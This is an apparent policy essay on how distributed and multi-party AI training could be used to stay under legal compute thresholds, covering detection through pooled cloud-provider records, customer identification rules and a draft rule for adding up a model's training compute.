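Joint use is a useful test only if distant sites can train one model together. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) classifies training by how many sites and how many parties take part. xAI trained Grok 3 at one site. In distributed training, one party uses several sites, as OpenAI did for GPT-4.5. In decentralised training, several parties contribute from different sites, as they did for INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion parameters.

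Training one model across distant clusters is difficult because the chips ordinarily have to synchronize after every step. *Agora* (2026) describes the usual method, data parallelism, in which each group of chips holds a copy of the model and processes part of the data. The groups then exchange gradients, the proposed corrections to the parameters, and apply the same update before any group continues. This keeps the copies identical but requires fast links, similar chips and a stable pool of hardware.

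A model with 100 billion parameters produces 200 gigabytes of gradients per training step if each parameter's gradient takes two bytes. Sending them once over a 300 Gbit/s connection takes about 5.3 seconds. If the sites do this at every step, expensive chips can be idle much of the time.

Newer methods let each site work alone for longer. In DiLoCo (Distributed Low-Communication), which researchers at Google DeepMind developed, each site trains its own copy of the model for many steps before the sites combine their results. An improved version sends different parts of the model at different times, while the chips keep calculating. This version, combined with gradients that use four bits per number, reduces the load on the network about a hundredfold compared with simple data parallelism, according to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale*. In the example,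 the average time to send the data would fall from 5.3 seconds per step to about 0.05.

A legal threshold of 100 or 300 Gbit/s for the connection between clusters reflects what conventional training needs. As training methods that need less bandwidth improve, the threshold becomes a worse test of whether clusters are training a model together. A legislator who relied on network speed would have to keep revising the figure.

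Large companies already train models across sites. Google trained Gemini 1 Ultra in several data centres, according to SemiAnalysis, a chip-industry research firm. NVIDIA's training software can now divide the work according to the speed of the links within and between clusters. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, April 2026) presents a version of this training for distant data centres that needs less bandwidth and copes better with hardware failures.

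That resilience is a problem for the EU ETS interruption test. If the other sites can continue when one drops out, they look as independent as Granarolo's heating plant and cogeneration unit, even though they are all producing the same model. A better test for training is whether a site's updates enter the final parameters.

Clusters used for the same training run could be very far apart. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* examines a training run that would draw 10 gigawatts from 23 existing gas power plants, with a 4,800 km fibre network connecting the data centres, and concludes that it is technically feasible. Developers would spread out training in this way to use spare electricity rather than to avoid regulation.

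Sites of this size would also be large enough to report individually. Ten gigawatts split among 23 sites is about 435 megawatts per site. If a chip with a peak of 10^15 FLOP per second needs 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of cooling and other equipment, an average site would hold about 310,000 chips and have a capacity of 3.1 × 10^20 FLOP per second, three times the threshold in the executive order. Spreading a run over many sites therefore does not make the individual clusters small, at least for the largest developers.

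Projects that use the ordinary internet are much further from the frontier, though they are growing. *Covenant-72B* (2026) describes a 72-billion-parameter model trained over the internet by participants who did not have to trust one another. The model has about seven times as many parameters as INTELLECT-1. Parameter count alone is a poor guide to total compute, which also depends on the number of training tokens. At six operations per parameter per token, a model of this size reaches 10^25 FLOP only after about 23 trillion tokens.

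Training across sites has two disadvantages, the first of which is lost time. If waiting for data reduced utilisation at the two 60,000-chip sites from 40% to 36%, they would need about 27 days instead of 24 to perform 10^26 operations. Few developers would abandon a large project because of a three-day delay.

The other drawback is a possible loss of quality, which is harder to measure. *What happens when nanochat meets DiLoCo?* (2025) tested low-communication training in nanochat, an open-source project for building small chat models, during both pre-training and fine-tuning. It reports "critical limitations" and argues that the effects on quality and later adaptation need more study. This is a reason not to assume that a model trained this way will match a conventionally trained one, but because the models were small, it is weak evidence about what a well-funded company could achieve.

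### Does this defeat compute thresholds?

Dean Ball, who co-wrote the Carnegie proposal to regulate companies instead of models, argued in 2024 that training across many facilities can hide the full scale of a developer's computing from the state. His main example in *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds*, an essay in his newsletter Hyperdimensional, is a rule requiring data centres to verify the identity of customers who use a large amount of compute. Each data centre's operator would see only the part of the work done there.

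Ball was less worried about OpenAI and its main competitors than about some other actor who wanted to stay hidden. He was also unsure whether training could span data centres with different owners or types of chip, and how far apart the data centres could be. But he expected progress, because almost everyone in AI would gain from it. Large companies could pool their facilities, universities could combine their few hundred chips, and Chinese developers could make better use of the hardware available to them under American export controls.

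Much of that progress has since happened, so Ball's technical doubts are now a weaker reason to trust compute thresholds. His argument is strong against rules that assess each facility separately, but weaker against a threshold on the total compute used to train a model, such as the one in the EU's AI Act. Under that kind of threshold, a developer that uses a total of 10^26 FLOP across five sites has the same legal duty as one that uses it all at a single site. Splitting the training does affect how easily an authority can discover a developer that doesn't report the total.

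Transformer's March 2025 article *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* reports the researcher Ege Erdil's view that training a frontier model on a network of ordinary computers is almost impossible, because the internet is too slow and unreliable. Using several small data centres is more plausible. This matters for enforcement because an authority can hope to keep track of data centres but could never register millions of home computers.

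*Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) finds that advances in distributed training could allow frontier-scale training without one large data centre, so regulators must design rules that detect and prevent evasion. It recommends basing cluster thresholds on both memory and compute, along with whistleblowing, chip tracking and forensic accounting.

Memory is a useful second measure because it determines how large a model the hardware can hold, while speed determines how long training takes. With a common training method, each parameter needs about 16 bytes for its value, its gradient and the records used to update it. A model with 100 billion parameters therefore needs about 1.6 terabytes, before counting intermediate results. In methods such as DiLoCo, each site normally keeps a complete copy of the model, so measuring memory can identify a site that could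 help train a large model even if its speed is unremarkable.

Other proposals, including some for international agreements, count chips. An inspector can do this without access to the developer's software or a decision about which numerical precision to use. A draft US export rule had tiers based on chip counts, the lowest for shipments of up to 1,000 Nvidia GB300 chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *US govt revokes controversial AI hardware export rule*. The government withdrew the draft in March 2026.

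A limit on the number of chips allows more computing power when the chips are faster. Reaching 10^20 FLOP per second takes 100,000 chips with a peak of 10^15 FLOP per second, but only 40,000 with a peak of 2.5 × 10^15. A treaty meant to last for years could solve this by expressing every chip as an equivalent number of one reference chip. It would still have to specify whether the count applies to a building, an owner or all the chips that work on one AI model, because neither chip counts nor memory thresholds determine which machines to count together.

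## Finding splits that nobody declares

An authority can add up only the parts it knows about. In the EU ETS, the parts of an installation are hard to hide. An inspector can count the boilers, read their rating plates, and check them against the permit and any binding decision that limits their capacity. The inspector can also check the gas supplier's bills, which include the fuel for any boiler the operator failed to mention.

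Operators have to apply for permits themselves, so an authority may not know about a plant whose operator never applied. But the equipment stays on site as evidence. The parties in *Apollo Tyres* argued about how to count three boilers whose existence they did not dispute.

Computation leaves much less physical evidence, because chips look the same after training as before. Each stage produces a file of parameters, which the developer can copy to another provider's cluster, perhaps in another country, and train further there. An inspector who visited both data centres would find nothing to connect them. The evidence that the stages belong together is in the providers' usage records, and each provider has only its own.

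### Five assumptions about cloud providers

Seferis and Fist (2026), in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, propose linking those records. Compute structuring means splitting or disguising computing jobs in order to avoid regulation. They consider jobs that run one after another, jobs that run side by side, and training disguised as other work. Their method depends on five assumptions:

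1. Fewer than ten cloud providers have enough hardware to train a frontier model.
2. These providers can record each job's hardware, duration, network traffic and energy use without reading the customer's code or data.
3. They can verify who their customers are.
4. They report large jobs, and the customers behind them, to one another or to a central body.
5. A developer wants to finish training within about 18 months.

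Providers already collect most of the usage data and customer details for billing and maintenance, but Seferis and Fist describe reporting as only partially in place. They see the main obstacle as political, because the United States, the EU and China would need to coordinate.

The time limit matters because the method is meant to slow secret training rather than make it impossible. Seferis and Fist consider it safe enough if a developer has to spread the work over three years or more, since other developers will have moved far ahead by then.

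They also think the exact number of providers is unimportant, which is doubtful. They count companies that could train a whole frontier model, but a developer who splits the work needs only companies that can handle a part. A register limited to the ten largest providers would therefore miss any training done at smaller ones.

### Adding up one customer's jobs

The provider first filters jobs by comparing each one with limits on total operations, operations per second and the network speed between machines. A job counts as training if it exceeds all three limits or if the customer declares it as training. A job that exceeds only one or two counts as potential training, and the provider ignores the rest. Disguising a job does little to evade this filter, because a developer can add fake activity but cannot remove the computation and traffic that the training needs.

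For a legal threshold of 10^26 operations, Seferis and Fist suggest setting the filter's limit on total operations at 10^24, a hundredth of the threshold. A job of 10^24 operations costs about 1.4 million dollars at two dollars per chip-hour and the chip speed used earlier.

The next step is to add up each customer's jobs. Suppose one customer has these three:

| Provider | Period | Operations |
|---|---|---|
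| A | January to March | 4 × 10^25 |
| B | April to June | 4 × 10^25 |
| C | April to June | 3 × 10^25 |

The method always adds jobs that follow one another, so those at A and B come to 8 × 10^25. It adds jobs that run at the same time only if they exchange more than a set amount of data. If the jobs at B and C exchange more than that, the total is 1.1 × 10^26, and an inspector looks into the customer. Otherwise, no combination exceeds 8 × 10^25.

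However, this customer's speed would already have attracted attention. The method also limits average operations per second, and Seferis and Fist would set that limit low enough that training a frontier model below it takes at least three years. For a model that needs 10^26 operations, the limit is about 10^18 per second, or about 2,600 chips at 40% utilisation. The job at provider A alone ran at about five times that rate.

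A limit this low makes splitting much less useful, but it also causes false alarms. A company that runs a chatbot on 3,000 chips would exceed it without training anything. Seferis and Fist accept this because they expect few companies to operate at that scale and consider a missed training run worse than an unnecessary inspection. Their argument is weaker for the AI Act's threshold of 10^25 operations, where the same calculation gives a limit of about 260 chips, which a start-up or a university might well use.

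An alarm also does not show whether the law applies, because the method would add the jobs at A and B together even if they had trained two unrelated models. To find out whether the models are related, the inspector needs to know which parameters each job started from.

The formal algorithm takes a list of jobs that are running or planned, so it would leave finished jobs out of the sum. To catch training done in successive stages, the authority would need to keep finished jobs on the list for about three years.

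The method adds up jobs by customer, so it counts two affiliates as two customers unless someone has recorded their common owner. It would also count unrelated companies that agree to share the work as separate customers, because they have no common owner. New York's law could treat those companies as one person acting in concert, but the register would not show their agreement.

### Where detection fails

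The method cannot detect parallel training if the parts exchange almost no data, but most training across sites exchanges more than that. In the earlier example of a 100-billion-parameter model, 100,000 steps of conventional training would send about 20,000 terabytes of gradients between two sites. In small experiments that Seferis and Fist cite, researchers reduced communication by a factor of about 500. The same reduction here would still leave about 40 terabytes, sent at regular intervals. An authority would notice this traffic if it set its limit at a thousandth of the conventional amount (20 terabytes), but not at a hundredth (200 terabytes).

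Those experiments used four servers with eight chips each and models of at most 1 billion parameters, so Seferis and Fist doubted that the approach would work at the frontier. Their doubt is less reassuring now that developers have trained a 72-billion-parameter model over the internet. A more serious gap arises when a developer trains parts of a model independently and combines them only at the end. The Commission's guidelines count the compute used to train all the merged parameters, so the law could cover such a model even though its usage records show only separate jobs.

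If the parts could also be small, detection would be harder still. Seferis and Fist suggest that authorities might then need chips that can prove what they have computed. They cite research estimating that manufacturers would need two to four years to build this into their hardware.

Other changes would weaken the method more gradually. If the compute needed for a given capability falls by two-thirds each year, as some research suggests, a limit of 10^26 would have to fall to about 1.1 × 10^25 after two years to cover equally capable models. Removing the safety training from a published model takes so little compute that a register of large jobs would not show it.

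Seferis and Fist make a good case that most large splits would leave traces in pooled records, but they analyse scenarios and report no measurements of their own. They did not test the method on real or simulated usage records, so nobody knows what share of splits it would catch or how many false alarms it would raise. They also acknowledge that public datasets of cloud jobs do not represent frontier training.

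### Checking what a developer declares

If a developer has declared a model's training compute, an authority can compare the hardware-based and design-based estimates that Erben and colleagues want developers to report. Erben and colleagues note that the AI Act already lets the Commission request the data behind these estimates. They would treat a difference of more than a factor of ten as evidence that the developer had broken the rules, since honest estimates can differ by a factor of two.

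The authority could derive a third estimate from electricity use. At the earlier figure of 1.4 kilowatts per chip, the 6.9 million chip-hours needed for 10^25 FLOP use about 9.7 gigawatt-hours.

The developer supplies all these figures, so comparing them cannot expose a consistent lie. The comparison is particularly weak at detecting splitting. In the earlier example of a model trained with 1.05 × 10^25 FLOP, a developer could leave the synthetic data out of both estimates. Both would then come to 8.5 × 10^24 FLOP, and the match would wrongly seem to confirm that total.

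Cloud providers' records are more independent. But rented capacity gives only an upper limit on training compute, since the customer may have used it for several purposes, and one provider's records cover only one part of a split. Erben and colleagues also find it unclear whether the AI Act gives authorities the power to demand this data. They suggest that developers voluntarily ask their providers for usage records as proof of compliance. This would help an honest developer under suspicion, but a dishonest one could submit one provider's records and omit another's.

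### Looking for training that nobody declared

One way to find undeclared training is to map the clusters that could be used for it. Erben and colleagues would draw on public announcements, such as Meta's about acquiring 350,000 Nvidia H100 chips, and possibly on compulsory reports of clusters and large chip sales. Satellite images and energy data could reveal unreported clusters, but because this monitoring is intrusive, they would reserve it for high-risk actors suspected of persistent fraud. The map would be like a list of boilers in the EU ETS, except that it would show only who could train a large model, not who had.

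The authority could also look for models that perform unusually well for their declared training compute, since capability rises with compute. This check suits threshold splitting because it examines the finished model, so the number of parts makes no difference. But better algorithms or distillation can produce the same result, and a developer can evade the check by training a model to do badly on the tests. An unusually high score is therefore a reason to ask questions, but doesn't by itself prove that the developer split the training.

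Employees are probably the best source of information about a split, because they know whether three jobs at three providers belong to one project. The AI Act already applies the EU's whistleblower directive to reports of breaches, and Erben and colleagues recommend protected channels for staff at both developers and cloud providers. An employee can reveal a common plan that appears in no usage record, and the authority can receive the report without access to a foreign data centre.

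### Customer identification by cloud providers

Banks must verify who their customers are and watch for suspicious transactions under "know your customer" rules. Heim and Egan (2023) recommended similar rules for cloud providers in *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)*, a comment to the US Commerce Department from when Biden's executive order was in force. Providers would identify customers who used more than 10^26 operations, with internal warnings at 50% and 80% of that amount, and would cut off anyone who reached the threshold without passing the check. They would also record a customer's key staff and beneficial owners (the people who ultimately own or control it), which would help link affiliates.

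Heim and Egan would have providers share information on customers approaching the threshold, to catch those who spread their work across providers. But a customer who uses 4 × 10^25 operations at each of three providers reaches only 40% of the threshold at each one and triggers no warning, although the total is 1.2 × 10^26. Sharing would have to start at a much lower level, perhaps near the 10^24 operations that Seferis and Fist propose for their filter.

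The United States does not appear to have adopted a general duty of this kind. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed that American cloud providers identify their foreign customers. According to the law firm Gibson Dunn's *U.S. Commerce Department Poised to Dramatically Expand Compliance Requirements*, providers would also have had to report transactions they knew could let a foreign person train a large model usable for cyberattacks. *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, in AGORA's collection of AI laws and proposals, lists the rule as not enacted. The rule would not have covered American developers who split their training. In December 2026, The News International's *Microsoft urges US cloud providers to screen AI customers* reported that Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, would again call on the government to make such screening compulsory.

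Export controls now contain narrower duties. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) changed how the agency reviews licences for exporting certain chips to China. The conditions, published in the Federal Register, require the recipient to use "rigorous" customer checks to prevent unauthorised remote access.

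Another BIS rule took effect on 19 November 2026 and applies to chips in data centres anywhere in the world. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an exporter needs a licence if it knows that a data centre will use the chips to provide "significant" computing capacity to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. BIS had treated renting out computing capacity as outside its export rules since 2009, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). BIS's own *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says the rule aims to prevent circumvention through data centres in third countries.

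Capacity is significant above 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. A chip that performs 10^15 operations per second with 16-bit numbers scores 16,000, so 750 such chips reach the threshold. If the chip is twice as fast with 8-bit numbers, its score stays the same. This avoids the doubt about numerical precision in Biden's cluster definition. That definition also had a far higher threshold, equivalent to 100,000 of these chips.

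The new rule's aggregation provision adds up capacity across "linked data centers", which share resources, balance their workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. It also takes account of the ultimate parent, so a Chinese group cannot escape the limit through a subsidiary elsewhere. Morrison Foerster advises operators with several sites to check whether the provision might add those sites together. But it does not pool the records of unconnected providers, and it measures capacity rather than the compute used for a particular model, so it would not reveal an American or European developer that had split a training run.

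Some chip sellers also ask who the final customers are. Faisal (2026), in *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs*, relays a report that Nvidia requires smaller cloud companies to hand over customer lists before it allocates chips to them. A seller with many such lists could see when one customer uses several providers, which no single provider can see. However, Nvidia has not published the requirement, and an authority could not base enforcement on a private company's allocation policy.

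### Privacy and commercial secrets

Identifying customers and totalling their usage reveals relatively little about their work. Heim and Egan would rely on chip-hours, the type of cluster and how its chips are networked, all of which a provider knows from the order and the bill. Some providers sell "confidential" computing, which makes it technically impossible for them to see what a customer is doing, but they still have to count the chip-hours.

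A pooled register is more sensitive, because it could show competitors when a company is training a model and on what scale. Providers that shared this information freely might also break antitrust law. Heim and Egan suggest sending some of the data only to the government. For customers near the threshold, they propose private set intersection, a cryptographic method that lets two parties find the entries their lists have in common without revealing the rest. A provider would then learn only that one of its large customers was also a large customer elsewhere.

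Seferis and Fist would replace customers' names with identifiers. Each customer must have the same identifier at every provider so that its jobs can be matched, and affiliates' identifiers must be linked. Some trusted body therefore has to know the customers' real names and owners. This is reasonable for monitoring a few very large customers, but harder to justify if the filter also includes companies that rent a few hundred chips.

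### Developers' own data centres and providers abroad

Google and some other leading developers train models in their own data centres, so the company reporting the jobs would also be the one an authority wants to check. Erben and colleagues acknowledge that provider records are less useful in such cases. Electricity use and chip purchases still give some independent evidence. A cluster of 100,000 chips at 1.4 kilowatts each draws 140 megawatts, which the local electricity company is bound to notice. That evidence can confirm the cluster's size, but only the developer's own records show how it divided the work among models.

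Foreign providers are a greater obstacle for the EU, since about 75% of data centres are outside Europe. A register that misses even one provider can understate a split model's total. Heim and Egan also warn that if one country acts alone, customers may move to providers elsewhere, and cloud companies may transfer their overseas data centres to foreign owners. They therefore recommend that the United States work with other countries that have many data centres, including the UK, Japan and Singapore.

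The EU has more influence over developers than over foreign cloud providers. A company that wants to sell a general-purpose model in Europe must document its training compute wherever the training took place, and the Commission can demand that documentation and impose fines. The Commission could ask for a list of every provider the developer used, then look for jobs run on providers missing from the list. These powers don't apply to a developer that never brings its model to the European market.

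## Drafting an aggregation rule for training compute and testing it

Suppose a developer trains a model with 4 × 10^24 FLOP and later fine-tunes it with another 1.5 × 10^24. An affiliate takes over the model, continues the training with 3 × 10^24 and releases the result in the EU. An independent contractor has used 2 × 10^24 to generate synthetic data for the developer's main run, and nobody has published that data. If the threshold is 10^25 FLOP, the model's legal status depends on which of these amounts the law adds together.

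### What to add

| What the law adds | Largest total, in FLOP | Above 10^25? |
|---|---|---|
| One training run | 4 × 10^24 | No |
| One company's training | 5.5 × 10^24 | No |
| The company group's training | 8.5 × 10^24 | No |
| The model's whole history | 1.05 × 10^25 | Yes |

The EU ETS adds up equipment that works together, not everything a company runs. The closest equivalent for AI is to add up the compute used over one model's history. A group total would miss the contractor's work in this case, and it would also put a group above the threshold for training three unrelated models with 4 × 10^24 FLOP each. Counting a model's history risks including work by people the latest developer has never met.

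A threshold on cluster capacity would not help in this example. A cluster of 10,000 chips, at the speed used earlier, could finish the main run in under 12 days, but its capacity would be 10^19 FLOP per second, a tenth of the threshold in Biden's executive order.

A drafter could also set a separate limit for later training, so that an authority could judge a modification without knowing how much compute went into the original model. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements, one of which would ban training above 10^24 FLOP and post-training above 10^23 FLOP. Under such a limit, a developer could still make ten modifications of 9 × 10^22 FLOP each, unless the law adds successive modifications together.

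An aggregation rule for training compute leaves a gap because it does not count inference compute, which a model uses to answer questions. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) estimates that using 100 to 1,000 times more inference compute than usual can often replace about 99% of the training compute, and it recommends taking this into account. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), no existing compute threshold regime attaches duties to inference compute.

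### What links the parts

The flow of parameters, data or scores described earlier can serve as the technical connection between jobs. This test is easy to apply to parameters, because a run either started from an earlier model's parameters or did not. Data is harder, because the EPZ case and *Granarolo* point to different results if the data could train any model. For a drafter worried about threshold splitting, it is safer to count the computation that produced private data, since a developer could otherwise move a fifth of the work to a contractor and leave it out of the total. This would overcount somewhat, because developers often use only part of a synthetic dataset and may not know how much computation produced that part.

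The rule needs a narrower test for when to count the compute used to train a separate teacher model. If that compute always counted, a small customer-service chatbot would exceed the threshold as soon as its developer trained it on a few answers from a frontier model. If it never counted, developers could still use private teacher models to stay below the threshold.

Pistillo and Villalobos suggest allowing for a compute saving of up to a factor of ten when a developer reuses a model in this way. A student trained with 6 × 10^24 FLOP would then count as up to 6 × 10^25, and a chatbot trained with 10^22 as only up to 10^23. An advantage of this approach is that nobody needs the teacher's records. However, they acknowledge that their estimates of savings come from experiments that were not designed to measure them, so a fixed multiplier would be crude. A simpler rule would count a separate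 model's training only if that model had no other use. That would cover a reward model built for one project, but a developer could avoid the rule by also using the teacher for something else.

### Over what period

If the count of training compute restarted each January, as it does for emissions, the developer in the example could easily stay below the threshold by spreading the work over two calendar years. Suppose the contractor generates the data in January 2027, the main run starts in March, the fine-tuning follows in September and the affiliate trains the model in February 2028. The total for 2027 is 7.5 × 10^24 FLOP, and the total for 2028 is 3 × 10^24. Even a rolling 12-month total would never exceed 8.5 × 10^24.

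Erben and colleagues report that frontier training runs usually last two to four months and will probably never exceed a year. A one-year window would therefore cover a single run but not a model that several companies develop in turn. Having no time limit is better, because the model's parameters keep the effect of old training.

This departs from the ETS and can overstate the contribution of old training runs. If better algorithms are equivalent to doubling compute every nine months, as the research cited earlier found, 4 × 10^24 FLOP spent three years ago gave a model about as much capability as 2.5 × 10^23 FLOP would today. Discounting older runs would correct this, but everyone would have to agree on the rate of algorithmic progress before calculating a total.

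A time window is more useful for public data. Casper and colleagues suggested six months for a similar exception, and a window of that length would deter last-minute publication here.

### What is too small to count

Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds: Features and Functions in AI Regulation*, argued against counting fine-tuning at all. They wrote that it used little compute compared with pre-training, that developers repeat it many times, often on models that other companies trained, and that scaling laws describe the effect of pre-training. The claim about compute was reasonable for the models of the time. Erben and colleagues, including Heim, estimate that one kind of fine-tuning used only about 1% of the compute for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. But the claim does not fit a developer who deliberately moves work into later stages. In the example, fine-tuning uses 37.5%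 as much compute as the main run.

Pistillo and Villalobos proposed counting fine-tuning under Biden's order only if it exceeded 15% of the original training compute. They chose 15% because they found a statistically significant performance improvement of about 2% when fine-tuning used 14.4% of the original compute. If the limit applied to each round separately, a developer could fine-tune five times at 14%, for a total of 70%, without any of it being counted. The 3 MW limit in the EU ETS has the same weakness.

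A cap on the total compute left out avoids that problem, but the cap must be low. Under the 20% limit that Erben and colleagues propose, the developer in the example could leave out the contractor's data and fall below the threshold. A fixed allowance of 2 × 10^23 FLOP, or 2% of the threshold, is safer. That much compute costs about 280,000 dollars at two dollars per chip-hour, which should cover most minor jobs, and a developer can apply the allowance without knowing the model's exact total.

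Some small jobs increase a model's capability more than their compute suggests. Erben and colleagues cite research in which fine-tuning raised a small model's score on a mathematics test from 45% to 68% with about 2% more compute. This is a limitation of using compute to predict capability, and removing the allowance would not solve it, because another 2% rarely takes a model over the threshold.

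### Who reports

The EU ETS identifies an operator by control, but several companies may share control of a model's training or pass it from one to another. The AI Act's concept of a provider is a better starting point for an aggregation rule, because somebody has to put the finished model on the market.

A provider that must answer for the whole training history may not have the other companies' records, so the law can require affiliates and contractors to hand over their figures. The provider may also have done almost none of the training. The law can exempt providers whose own share is small, as long as it counts their affiliates' work as their own. Otherwise a group could claim the exemption by giving the last small step to a subsidiary.

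The share should be relative to the model's size, like the European Commission's one-third criterion. One tenth of the total is a possible compromise. If each company in a chain stays just below that share, doubling a model's compute takes seven companies. It would take only three if each could add a third of what it received.

### What happens above the threshold

Once a model exceeds the threshold, every later version should carry the same duties, however little training it adds, just as an ETS permit includes even the smallest boilers. Otherwise, a provider could escape those duties by giving the next version a new name.

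An installation can leave the EU ETS by removing boilers, but a model's cumulative training compute cannot decrease. Models that turn out to be harmless therefore need another way out of the rules, and the AI Act provides one by letting providers contest their model's classification. A provider that succeeds must notify the Commission again when the relevant facts change substantially.

Companies would still have a reason to split training because their duties increase suddenly at the threshold. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) observes that most risks vary continuously, while thresholds divide companies into separate groups. A lighter set of duties just above the threshold, modelled on Article 27 of the ETS Directive (*Exclusion of small installations subject to equivalent measures*), would reduce the jump. However, companies might then try to stay below the upper end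 of the lighter range.

### A clause against abuse

The EU's general ban on abuse of law would apply to an aggregation rule anyway, but *Granarolo* shows how easily a single commercial reason can defeat a claim of abuse. A drafter could lower the standard so that avoiding the threshold need only be one of the main aims of an arrangement, rather than the only one. That would cover a developer who "published" data on a website that nobody could find, or who gave a private teacher model some trivial second task.

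A broad clause makes the law less predictable for developers with good reasons to divide their work, such as cheaper chips or spare electricity at another site. The authority should therefore have to prove that the developer split the work to stay below the threshold, and the only consequence should be that the excluded work counts toward it.

### A draft rule

The following text is an illustration, and it assumes the AI Act's definition of a provider and its threshold of 10^25 FLOP.

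1. A model's training compute is the total number of operations in all jobs that updated its parameters, updated earlier parameters from which they derive, or generated data or scores for those updates. Each job counts once, whoever performed it and however long ago.
2. The training of a separate model counts only if that model had no use except to train this one. Generating data does not count if the data was publicly accessible for at least six months before the training that used it began.
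3. A provider may leave out jobs that together used no more than 2 × 10^23 operations. It must estimate any other job for which it cannot obtain records.
4. If the total exceeds 10^25, the duties for such models apply to a provider that contributed at least a tenth of it. A provider's contribution includes jobs that it ordered, and jobs that its affiliates or others performed under a common plan with it. All work by affiliates on the same model counts as part of a common plan unless the provider proves otherwise.
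5. The provider must notify the authority before starting a job that it expects to take the total above 10^25. Anyone who uses more than 10^24 operations on a model must keep a list of the jobs. Affiliates and contractors must give the provider their figures.
6. The duties apply to every later version that the provider releases. For totals up to 2 × 10^25, the authority may accept simpler measures that control the risks equally well.
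7. The authority may count work that clauses 2 to 4 would leave out if it proves that avoiding a limit in this rule was a main aim of the arrangement.

### Applying the rule to the affiliate's model

All four parts of the example count, for a total of 1.05 × 10^25 FLOP. The main run, the fine-tuning and the affiliate's training count because they updated parameters from which the final model derives, and the contractor's work counts because it generated private data for the main run. The affiliate is the provider of the released version and performed 29% of the computation itself, so it has the duties even without the presumption about affiliates.

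If the affiliate's training was not part of the original plan, the affiliate must notify the authority before that training starts. If the group planned all the stages together, the developer should notify the authority before the main run. The Commission likewise expects providers to estimate their cumulative compute before pre-training begins. Erben and colleagues would ask for a first notice three to four weeks ahead and more detail once the model exists, since an authority can learn little about a model's risks before training.

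Selling the affiliate to an outside investor before it trains the model would not change the result. The affiliate would still start from the developer's parameters and contribute 29% of the total compute. Selling one of two 12 MW boilers may take both out of the EU ETS, but this rule counts a model's earlier training regardless of who owns the companies that did it. If the affiliate instead trained a new model from random parameters, using none of the developer's data, there would be two models, trained with 7.5 × 10^24 and 3 × 10^24 FLOP. Neither would exceed the threshold, which is the right result because neither model builds on the other's training.

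The Commission's guidelines would probably cover the original example too. If the affiliate acted on the developer's behalf, its training belongs to the same model. If it acted independently, it would have to include the earlier training, because it added more than half as much compute as had directly updated the developer's model, well above the one-third criterion.

The two approaches differ if the group moves more of the work to the start. Suppose the developer uses 5.5 × 10^24 FLOP for the main run, the affiliate adds only 1.5 × 10^24, and the other amounts stay the same, so the total is still 1.05 × 10^25. The affiliate has added only about a fifth of the relevant compute, so under the guidelines the Commission would have to show that the affiliate acted on the developer's behalf or changed the model significantly. Under the draft, the affiliate's 14% share of the total is enough.

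The example exceeds the threshold by only 5%, so removing any one part would bring the total below it. Measurement matters just as much, because the Commission accepts estimates with a 30% margin of error, and even a precise aggregation rule cannot produce a precise total from such rough figures. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that existing compute rules also rely on figures that developers report themselves. The job list in clause 5 would at least let an authority repeat the calculation and look for missing stages.

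A developer tempted to hide a stage would have to weigh the saving against a fine. At two dollars per chip-hour, all the computing in the example costs about 14.6 million dollars. Under the AI Act, the maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher, so even a small company could pay more than it spent on training.

### Researchers who build on an open model

Suppose a company publishes a model trained with 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP, and 60 unrelated university groups each adapt it with 10^22 FLOP, at a cost of about 14,000 dollars per group. A rule that added all the work based on the open model would reach 1.01 × 10^25 FLOP and might treat every group as part of a project above the threshold. The draft instead counts only the compute in each model's own history. Each university's version has a total of 9.51 × 10^24 FLOP, so no group has any duties.

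The groups could also work in succession, each starting from the previous group's version. The 51st version would then pass 10^25 FLOP. But the group that made it would have contributed only 0.1% of the total and would be exempt under clause 4, as would the groups after it, so nobody would have duties for these versions. This is a reasonable consequence of leaving researchers alone, because 51 small additions would increase the model's compute by only about 5%.

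The exemption is harder to defend when the contributors are companies with larger budgets. Several unrelated companies could each add 9% and pass the model on, and clause 4 would apply only if an authority could prove a common plan. To cover such chains, the Commission still needs its power to designate a model because of its capabilities.

The draft may also cover too much. A start-up that adapts an open model trained with 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, about as much as Llama 3.1 405B, would acquire duties once it added about 4.2 × 10^24 FLOP. Under the Commission's criterion, the limit would be about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP. Reaching the draft's lower limit would cost nearly 6 million dollars in computing, so it is unlikely to affect hobbyists, but the start-up's version may be no more dangerous than the original. The rule would be more acceptable if it limited the start-up's duties to the risks its changes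 create.

### How many models the rule would add

*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, April 2025) forecasts how many models will exceed various compute thresholds. It projects the total compute available for training and divides it among models of different sizes, following the pattern from 2017 to 2023. The table gives the median forecasts, with 90% intervals in brackets.

| By the end of | Above 10^25 FLOP | Above 10^26 FLOP |
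|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 (32 to 64) | 7 (3 to 11) |
| 2026 | 77 (51 to 119) | 24 (12 to 38) |
| 2027 | 117 (76 to 201) | 47 (27 to 81) |
| 2028 | 165 (103 to 306) | 81 (45 to 148) |

A month later, Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) gave a similar estimate for the higher threshold, about 30 models by the start of 2027. The estimate was about 10 in a more cautious scenario and about 80 in a more aggressive one.

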